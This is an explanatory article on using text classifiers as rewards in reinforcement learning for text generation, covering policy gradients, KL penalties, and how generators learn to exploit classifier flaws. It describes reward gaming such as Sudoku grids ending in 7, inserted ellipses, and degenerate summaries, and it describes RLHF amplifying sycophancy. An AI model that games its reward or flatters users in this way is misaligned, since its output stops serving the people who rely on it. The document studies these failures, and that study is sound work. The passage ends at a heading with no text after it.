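# Side effects of using text classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning for text generation

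## How a text classifier becomes a training reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. A text classifier takes a finished passage and returns the probability that a label such as "positive" or "polite" fits it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, can use this probability as a reward for the language model. The language model produces passages, the classifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model until high-scoring passages become common. The scores rise, but other features of the text often change too, such as its length, the phrases it uses and sometimes its grammar.

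The *generator* is the language model being trained, also called the policy in reinforcement learning. A *classifier reward* is the classifier's output when used as the training signal. The *target attribute* is the quality the classifier's builders wanted it to detect, such as positive feeling for a sentiment classifier.

One example is a film-review task that researchers have used for years. The generator receives the opening of a real review from IMDB, a collection of 50,000 labelled reviews, and has to complete it positively. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) included this task in a benchmark for reinforcement learning on text, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward.

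### One training step

Let the prompt be "We saw this on a wet Tuesday and". The generator samples two replies:

- "it was a joy from start to finish, highly recommended"
- "it drags in the middle, but the ending is lovely"

Both go to the classifier, which returns 0.95 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The classifier is frozen, meaning that nothing in the loop alters it. Only the generator's weights change, and they change so as to raise the average score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write that goal as an expected reward:

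$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the collection D, π is the generator with adjustable weights θ, y is a reply that the generator samples, and r is the score.

To raise J, the procedure needs its gradient, the direction in which to nudge the weights. That gradient is a sum over every possible reply of the reply's score times the gradient of its probability. Nobody can list every possible reply. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over replies drawn from the generator, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The log-probability of a reply is in turn the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. The result is the policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives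 in full:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The number b is a baseline, roughly a typical score. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, set it to 0.5 because half of their classifier's training examples were polite and half were rude. With that baseline, the first review above gets a multiplier of +0.45, which makes each of its words more likely in its context, and the second gets −0.10, which makes each of its words less likely. Niu and Bansal point out that flipping the sign of the reward would train the model to be rude.

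Ziegler and colleagues and many later groups use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes several such steps on one batch of samples. PPO weights each word's update by the ratio of the word's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the rewarded direction, PPO stops updating the word, which limits how much one batch can change the generator.

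A popular related algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, as Wu (2025) explains in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards. With either algorithm, set-ups that use a classifier reward usually keep a frozen copy of the generator from before training, called the *reference model*. They subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the generator's word probabilities move away from the copy's.

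The loop runs many times. Ziegler and colleagues sampled 2 million replies in batches of 1,024, or about 2,000 rounds. The classifier stays frozen, so an odd phrase that scores well in round 50 still scores well in round 1,500. In other experiments, they retrained their reward model on new human judgements during the run, but this requires paying people to judge text throughout training.

The scale of the score also matters. Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier's log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), while Niu and Bansal used the probability p itself. When the probability that a review is positive rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a gain of only 0.04, the log odds rise from 2.9 to 4.6. With log odds, making a clearly positive review even more positive therefore still raises the reward substantially.

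### One score for many words

The review containing "drags" presumably scored low because of that word, but the update also pushes down "lovely", "the" and the comma. In the review that scored 0.95, "joy" gets exactly the same upward push as "from".

Working out how much each word contributed to a whole-text score is called the credit-assignment problem. Lambert notes that the simpler algorithms give every word in a reply the same multiplier. PPO in its usual form adds another network, a value function, which estimates at each word how much reward is still to come, so that different words get different multipliers. This helps, but the value function learns only from the same whole-text scores, and its figure for any single word is still an estimate. Averaging over thousands of samples also helps, because training raises the probability of a word unrelated to the score about as often as it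 lowers it.

Children learning to talk face a version of the same difficulty. When a parent says "what?", the child learns that something in the sentence went wrong, but not which part. This similarity is why Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) could study the difficulty with small language models in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*.

### Why people use classifiers anyway

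Text generators usually learn from examples of the text they should produce. For style, those examples often do not exist. Niu and Bansal had 245,000 conversations from film scripts, but no polite rewrites of them. They also had about 5,500 requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange that people had rated for politeness. A classifier trained on these requests could score any reply to a line of dialogue, so they did not need the rewrites.

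The policy gradient formula contains the gradient of the generator's log-probabilities but not the gradient of the score r, so r can be any procedure that takes a text and returns a number. Many useful measures of text quality have no usable derivative with respect to individual words, and Ramamurthy and colleagues give this as a main reason for using reinforcement learning.

Training a classifier can also require little data. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Few-Shot Text Generation Adaptation* (2021) proposes classifiers that learn from a handful of examples, for cases where text in the wanted style is scarce. The same paper notes that the generator can end up producing texts that the classifier scores highly but that people typically cannot read.

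### Where the labels come from

Three kinds of classifier turn up as rewards, and they differ in what their training labels record.

Attribute classifiers learn from passages that people have labelled with categories such as positive or negative, or polite or rude. The film-review classifier and Niu and Bansal's classifier are both of this type. The target attribute is at least explicit, since somebody wrote it down before the labelling began.

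Response classifiers learn from what a conversation partner did next. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they raised the share to 10% in their set of a million examples. They then trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and the reply whether a heart would follow. Liu and colleagues did something similar with transcripts of parents and young children. Their reward models take a child's sentence alone and predict a property of the parent's next turn, such as its warmth or how much of the child's sentence structure it reuses. These models predict a number instead of a class, but the training loop is the same. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for papers for a workshop on training language models with little text, describes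 a yes-or-no version, in which the reward is 0 if the sentence would probably set off a particular kind of parental response and 1 if not. Labels of this kind cost almost nothing, but a heart or a parent's "what?" can have many causes besides the quality researchers care about.

Preference classifiers, which most of the literature simply calls reward models, learn from comparisons. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert sets out, turns the choice into a probability:

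$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the score of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Only differences count: adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 means little on its own. The person choosing between two endings for the wet-Tuesday review may be going by cheerfulness, wit or spelling, and the label does not record which.

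Ziegler and colleagues compared an attribute classifier with a preference classifier. They trained one generator on the log odds of a classifier of Amazon product reviews, and another on a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices of the more "positive and happy" continuation. Labellers preferred the second generator's output in 77% of cases. The gap is large, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously. The texts were continuations of book excerpts, so a classifier trained on product reviews was scoring fiction. The labellers also came from the same company that had supplied the training choices, and Ziegler and colleagues point out this circularity. The choices were noisy as well, since the researchers agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time when picking the most positive of four continuations, compared with 25% expected by chance.

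### Measuring what else changed

A *side effect* is any change in the generated text other than the intended change in the target attribute. If the film-review generator starts to close every review with "highly recommended", that is a side effect, however positive the reviews are. Han and colleagues observed one in their chatbot, which repeated sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" when they put too much weight on hearts.

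Three measures come up again and again in studies of such changes, and each has its blind spots.

*Perplexity* is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity is 20. "This film is a joy" has a lower perplexity than "joy film a this is". Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, so Ramamurthy and colleagues report it alongside the sentiment score. In their film-review runs, perplexity rose when they removed the KL penalty.

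*Grammaticality* is whether sentences follow the rules of grammar. For example, "This film are a joy" is ungrammatical. Either people or software can judge grammaticality. Liu and colleagues used both a classifier built for conversations with children and a model that corrects grammatical errors.

*Distinct-n* measures variety as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "Great great great film" has four words, two of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), the reward for film reviews is the probability of the right sentiment plus distinct-1, which is included to discourage repetition. Training raised the total reward from 1.52 to 1.99, out of a possible 2, and the share of reviews with the right sentiment from 60% to 99%. Distinct-1 is computed there on one short continuation at a time, so a thousand reviews could all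 contain the same varied sentence and score perfectly. For this reason, distinct-n is also worth computing over a whole set of outputs.

### From polite dialogue to judge models

In 2018, Niu and Bansal trained a recurrent network, small by later standards, on film dialogue, adding the politeness reward to the ordinary training loss. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a large pretrained language model, and used their sentiment classifier mainly as a cheap substitute for human raters while they tested the method. Preference classifiers then became the dominant kind of reward classifier. They were central to training ChatGPT in 2022 and, according to Lambert, most later assistants.

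By 2025, response classifiers were being used to train large assistants. Han and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters using the heart classifier as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They sampled four replies at a time and trained the model on the highest-scoring one, a simpler method than the policy gradient it replaced.

A more recent method replaces the classifier's score with the verdict of a judge, a general language model given written instructions for grading a reply. Wu describes judges as increasingly popular because they can reason before they grade and write out their criticism, but Lambert writes that they tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models. Much of the newest reinforcement learning needs neither a classifier nor a judge, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code.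 No such check exists for tone or warmth, so learned scores are still used for those. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed checkable problems with preference rewards.

Researchers still use film reviews to test new algorithms. *PS-PPO* (2026) uses them to compare GRPO with a variant of PPO that needs less computation, reporting average reward, training time and memory. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier as its reward model and plots the reward against the generator's distance from the reference model, showing how far the generator had to move to reach a given reward.

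## Why training multiplies every feature that goes with a high score

With a KL penalty, a short formula gives the model that training would produce if it ran perfectly. The formula shows why features that the classifier does not measure can change along with those it does.

### The best generator under a KL penalty

For a given prompt x, training with the penalty tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

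Here π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from it. The generator that maximises J is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of each reply is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

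Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that into J, and the terms containing π_ref cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every generator. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The formula for π* is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

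Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The two reviews of the wet-Tuesday film score 0.95 and 0.40. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, then at β = 0.1 the ideal trained generator writes the first about 245 times (e^5.5) as often as the second.

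### A stock phrase

Suppose "highly recommended" appears in 5% of the reference model's reviews, and the phrase raises a review's score by 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the phrase, which start at 5 to 95, by exp(0.5/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of reviews with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 89% |
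| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

The phrase raises the classifier's score by the same amount in every row. The rows differ only in β, the weight of the penalty for drift, and halving β squares the multiplier. The phrase appears in one review out of eight at β = 0.5 and in nearly nine out of ten at β = 0.1, which someone who had tried only β = 0.5 might not expect.

### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version of this result. Let g be anything that one can count or measure in a text, such as its number of words, or 1 if it contains a certain phrase and 0 if not. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Then

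$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g,r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$$

where π_λ is the ideal generator at that λ. The proof is one use of the quotient rule. The average of g under π_λ is the reference model's average of g·exp(λr) divided by its average of exp(λr). Differentiating an exponential brings down a factor of r, and the two resulting terms are those on the right.

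The covariance is positive when texts with more of g tend to score higher, and training then increases g whether or not g caused the higher scores. For example, reviews get longer if longer reviews tend to score higher, and they mention the plot less often if reviews that mention it tend to score lower.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1−p)Δ, where p is the feature's current share and Δ is the gap between the average scores of texts with and without it. In the stock-phrase example, the share grows at a rate of 0.024 per unit of λ at the start and 0.125 when half the reviews contain the phrase, then more slowly as few reviews without it remain. Rare features therefore rise slowly at first, and features the reference model never produces do not rise at all. But a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so even gibberish can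 become common if it scores high enough.

When g is the score itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. So under the ideal solution, the average score never falls as the penalty weakens. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence from the reference model grows at a rate of λ times this variance. As long as outputs differ in score, weakening the penalty therefore increases both the average score and the drift from the reference model.

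As λ grows, a feature's share of outputs can also switch from falling to rising, because the rule uses the covariance under the current π_λ, where rare texts with very high scores count for more as λ increases. Suppose a trick appears in 5% of outputs and scores 1 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, while all other texts score 0.1. The trick scores worse on average, and at β = 0.5 its share falls to 4.4%. At β = 0.1 the rare successes outweigh the failures, and its share rises to 81%. A trial run with a strong penalty can therefore show a feature becoming rarer when a weaker penalty would make it more common. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar counterexample.

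They also tested the rule on real reward models, using sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, as the feature. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then drew N replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about the direction of change, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because keeping the best of N replies doesn't change the model's weights.

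### Features that come along for free

Now suppose that the classifier responds only to praise, and that punctuation has no effect on its score. Praise appears in 10% of the reference model's texts. Exclamation marks appear in 40% of the texts with praise and in 5% of the others, so their overall share is

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5%

Training raises praise to 80% of outputs. If praise earns 0.5 more reward, a β of about 0.14 is enough for that. Every praising text gets the same multiplier whether or not it has an exclamation mark, so the 40% and the 5% stay as they were. The new overall share is

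0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 5% = 33%

Exclamation marks have nearly quadrupled even though the classifier does not reward them. Removing punctuation before scoring the text would not help, because the score never depended on it. The extra marks come from the reference model, which learned from human writing that praise and exclamation marks often appear together.

Even if every text contained praise, this route could not raise the share of texts with exclamation marks above 40%. If the share among praising texts also rises, there is another cause. The classifier may be rewarding the marks directly, or it may be rewarding another feature that tends to come with them, such as stronger praise.

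### Probability or log odds

Because the formula depends on differences in score, the choice between probability and log odds affects the result of training. When the probability that a review is positive rises from 0.5 to 0.99, a probability reward rises by 0.49 and a log-odds reward by 4.6. When it rises further, from 0.99 to 0.999, the rewards rise by 0.009 and 2.3. With a probability reward, this second gain is about a fiftieth of the gain from making the review clearly positive, while with a log-odds reward it is half.

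With a probability reward, all clearly positive reviews get almost the same multiplier, so the generator keeps producing them in roughly the same proportions relative to each other. With log odds, the multiplier is (p/(1−p)) raised to the power 1/β, which has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Even at β = 1, a review scored 0.999 gets a multiplier about 10 times that of a review scored 0.99. Adding another "wonderful" is one likely way to raise the score from 0.99 to 0.999. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text if they optimised their log-odds score without a constraint.

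An unlimited score can also weaken the KL penalty's protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some generators can reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. A probability avoids this problem because it cannot be wrong by more than 1. Log odds are unbounded, so their errors could be heavy-tailed, but they aren't necessarily.

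The choice between probability and log odds matters less with GRPO, which in its standard form divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change the result. Suppose four replies have probabilities of 0.990, 0.992, 0.995 and 0.999. The best one ends up 1.5 standard deviations above the average if the reward is the probability, and 1.7 if it is the log odds. Because the division enlarges small differences between probabilities near 1, using the probability as the reward loses most of its effect in limiting the push toward even higher scores.

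### What happens without the penalty

As β shrinks towards zero, the multipliers in the formula grow without limit, and all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse.

Without a penalty, the goal is to maximize the average score. Suppose a generator writes two reviews equally often, one scoring 0.95 and the other 0.94. Its average is 0.945. Writing only the first review would raise the average to 0.95, so the best generator never writes the second. By the same reasoning, it writes only the highest-scoring text, or a mix of texts if several tie for the highest score. With a penalty at β = 0.1, the split between the two reviews would be about 52.5% to 47.5%.

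Korbak and colleagues stress that collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, because the average score does not measure variety. They concede that for a task like translation one might want only the best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is. In practice, training stops long before complete collapse, and researchers see repetition and less fluent text, as Ramamurthy and colleagues did when they removed the penalty from their film-review runs.

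*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the goal itself. It describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse and as needing careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes get less reward.

Korbak and colleagues see the penalty more favourably. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, or starting belief about what text looks like, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, or updated belief. The rewritten J above then shows that training with a KL penalty means bringing the generator as close as possible to this posterior. On this view, the penalty helps define the target, which is why the trained model can keep much of the reference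 model's fluency and variety.

On this reading, training can fail because the target is bad or because the model approximates a good target badly. The stock phrase in 89% of reviews and the exclamation marks in 33% of texts are part of the target, so a better training algorithm would produce them more reliably.

The Bayesian view does not guarantee variety either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty, the target itself tends to concentrate on few outputs. The same can happen when all good answers earn equal reward. Under the formula, if the reference model writes one good answer nine times as often as another and both score the same, the optimum keeps that ratio.

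### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a generator that can take on any probabilities and has trained for as long as necessary. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a real run fell short of this. They drew many continuations from a small GPT-2 model, reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best achievable sentiment score at each amount of drift, and compared this with what PPO reached. PPO still scored significantly lower after 2 million training samples, though longer training largely closed the gap. The comparison works only for modest drift, because at larger drift the high-scoring texts that determine the estimate are too rare to turn up in the sample.

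Rarity also limits training, because a generator can learn only from texts it samples. The generator also uses one set of weights for all prompts, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. A habit that raises scores on film reviews may therefore spread to prompts where it has no effect on the score.

Different algorithms also have different end points. Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO, as originally defined, does not settle on the exponential formula, partly because it divides by the standard deviation and partly because the gradient of its penalty differs from that of the ordinary KL divergence. With the ordinary KL penalty, the exponential form returns. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) obtains an exponential form for GRPO without clipping and with very large groups, but the formula uses the standardised score instead of the raw one. In both analyses, higher-scoring replies still gain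 at the expense of lower-scoring ones. This shift can be large. Vojnovic and Yun warn that the reward may largely determine the outcome when β is 0.04, the default in a popular software library.

Picking the best of N replies, which Han and colleagues did with N = 4 for their chatbot, uses only the ranking of the scores. If replies with the stock phrase always outscore replies without it, and 5% of replies contain the phrase before selection, then one round raises its share to 18.5% of the selected replies with N = 4 and 56% with N = 16. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance rule for this method too, with a power of each text's rank in place of its score.

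### Predicting a training run from earlier ones

If the formula is roughly right, it should be possible to predict what a new reward will do without training on it. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tried this in September 2026. They start with several generators that share a reference model, each already trained on a different reward. Suppose the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α_k. Substituting the sum into the formula gives

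$$\pi^*_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k\Big(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\alpha_k}$$

so the predicted generator is a weighted blend of the existing ones. To find the weights, PoEM scores a small set of sample texts with the new reward and fits those scores by linear regression, for which about 100 prompts were enough. It then applies the blend one token at a time, which is an approximation, since the formula is about whole texts.

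Most of the experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Twenty of the rewards were simple text statistics such as readability, formality and the share of modal verbs, and others came from reward models. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained generators on the new rewards to check the predictions. For combinations of reward models, PoEM achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from actual training. For combinations of text statistics, it achieved 83% to 100%, but only after they strengthened the blend. The training methods used there discard the scale of the reward, so the plain blend stayed too close to the reference model.

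PoEM also predicted separate properties of the output. For rewards that mixed correct mathematics with short answers, it came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The best single existing generator was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. When the existing generators had learned from a fixed set of reply pairs instead of their own samples, the blend matched the trained model's reward but often had different word probabilities.

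Rewards that are not combinations of old ones are harder. For these, PoEM first computes a coverage score, the share of the variation in the new reward that the existing generators can explain on samples left out of the fit. Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it gains less than half as much reward as training does and is no closer to the trained model than the reference model is. Failures occurred in 3 of the 23 predictions with good coverage and 15 of the 27 with poor coverage.

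Hamidieh and colleagues found that twenty different rewards pushed the generator in only about half as many directions as the rewards themselves vary in. If training were perfect, the two numbers would be about equal, because the change in a text's log-probability would equal its reward divided by β, apart from a constant for each prompt. They suggest that a reference model may offer only a few directions that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards share useful behaviours. Either way, rewards for different qualities can change the text in similar ways.

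Hamidieh and colleagues say PoEM would be most useful for predicting unintended effects, but they have not tested whether it can. Their analysis suggests it could miss some, because a rare text that exploits the reward may be absent from the small set of samples. The coverage score would then look fine even if that text came to dominate the trained generator's output.

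## Why classifiers give high scores to the wrong features

Some features spread through a generator's output because the classifier overrates them, while others, such as exclamation marks, can spread just because they accompany praise. A *shortcut feature* is a surface pattern that raises the classifier's score even when the target attribute is absent. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces such patterns to three sources. Annotators may mislabel a whole group of texts in the same way. Correctly labelled texts may contain a pattern that happens to correlate with good quality in that collection. The generator may also write texts unlike any in the labelled data, for which the classifier's score is little better than a guess.

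Pang and colleagues used Sudoku for their controlled experiments because a simple program can check whether a grid is valid, while there is no definitive way to check a text's style. A finished grid has 81 digits and is valid if no row, column or three-by-three box contains a digit twice. They wrote each grid as a line of text, gave a tiny generator the first 36 to 80 digits and had it write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

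### Five hundred wrong labels

The classifier learned from a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the data) broke the rules. These were the only grids that ended in the digit 7. The mislabelling simulates annotators who make the same mistake on every text about some rare topic.

The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on grids held back for testing. Yet when Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 complete but invalid grids ending in 7, it rated all of them valid. During reinforcement learning, the average reward climbed above 0.8 and about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, but the share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout training.

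A generator trained to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, including those labelled wrongly, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Only one in a thousand of those training grids ends in 7, so imitation doesn't encourage the generator to write a final 7 more often than that. Reinforcement learning does, because a final 7 earns nearly full reward whatever comes before it.

### Correct labels, accidental patterns

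A second version trained the classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labeled. The last row of a valid grid has nine different digits, while 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit in that row. A classifier could therefore label almost every grid correctly by checking only the last nine digits for repeats. The trained classifier scored 99.9% on the test.

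In the first 1,500 training steps, the generator wrote about 133,000 outputs with no repeated digit in the last row, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The average reward was 0.983 for these invalid outputs, 0.999 for the valid ones, and 0.670 for outputs that did repeat a digit. Avoiding a repeat therefore raised the average reward by about 0.31, while getting the rest of the puzzle right added only 0.016. The choice of invalid examples probably matters a lot. In the version with wrong labels, 300,000 of the invalid grids were made by swapping two cells in a valid grid, and near misses like these force a classifier to learn more of the rules.

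Pang and colleagues found the same thing in real data on Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked the wrong words in a set of translations, and a classifier learned to predict whether each word was free of error. The generator's reward was the sum of these word scores. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, since an ellipsis is seldom an error, so each extra ellipsis added almost a full point to the reward. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 in these runs.

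In other runs, generators overused different words. One overused "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the labelled data and which experts had passed about 95% of the time, and wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Another overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would only lead the generator to overuse new ones, possibly harder to notice.

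### Texts the classifier never saw

*Covariate shift* occurs when a model's inputs differ from its training data. In a third Sudoku version, every labelled grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. Its test accuracy was 96.5% because all the test grids also ended in 1. The generator's reward rose above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

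A summarisation experiment failed in a similar way. The generator had to write one summary that was faithful to every article in a group, and a classifier with 79% accuracy judged faithfulness. No summary in the labelled data was shorter than seven tokens, but after training, over 90% of the generator's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Such summaries are arguably faithful, since two words can hardly contradict an article, but nothing in the labelled data showed that they are useless.

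Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator using BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, as the reward. Of the 247,157 translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. On long sentences, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average of 42.7 and translations with little repetition 42.3, so it did not penalise repetition. The translator's output on long sentences grew more repetitive during training, even with a strong KL penalty. The average BLEURT score on the whole test set still rose from 63.9 to 65.5, which makes this failure easier to miss than those in the earlier examples.

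These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The models were small, and in the Sudoku runs Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest classifier reward, which favours exploitation of the classifier.

### What test accuracy leaves out

A classifier's error rate is an average over groups of texts:

$$\text{error rate}=\sum_g \text{share}(g)\times\text{error}(g)$$

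where share(g) is the proportion of texts in group g and error(g) is how often the classifier is wrong about them. The classifier is frozen, so training the generator leaves error(g) roughly as it was. What changes is share(g).

Grids ending in 7 made up 0.05% of the labelled data. Getting all of them wrong would lower a classifier's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, and here it didn't lower the measured accuracy at all, because the test labels contained the same mistake. After training, about 85% of the generator's outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, so the classifier was wrong about roughly 70% of the outputs or more. The outputs shifted this way because an undeserved high score reinforces an output as strongly as a deserved one, and writing a 7 is much easier than solving a Sudoku. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues more generally that accuracy on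 benchmark texts can mislead when the generator's own outputs differ from them.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automatic checkers used as rewards, mostly for mathematics and code, and conclude that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Systematic errors do more damage than random ones because the generator can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors in a checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was the opener "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%.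 A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage tracked the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by how often the generator used it at the start of training, which for a rare feature is essentially the covariance rule.

A more accurate checker can be a worse reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to check whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62. The generator reached an average of 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks when the original checker helped supply the reward, but peaked at 55.6% with the fine-tuned one. After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned checker,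 the reward surged, but scores from the larger model GPT-4o for the same answers did not, and later fell steeply. The generator had started to produce lone symbols and gibberish that the fine-tuned checker accepted.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts how well the model picks the best of several replies. Picking among replies leaves the generator unchanged, so the texts stay closer to what the benchmark covers. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the generator came from the same model family.

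### "I am a man"

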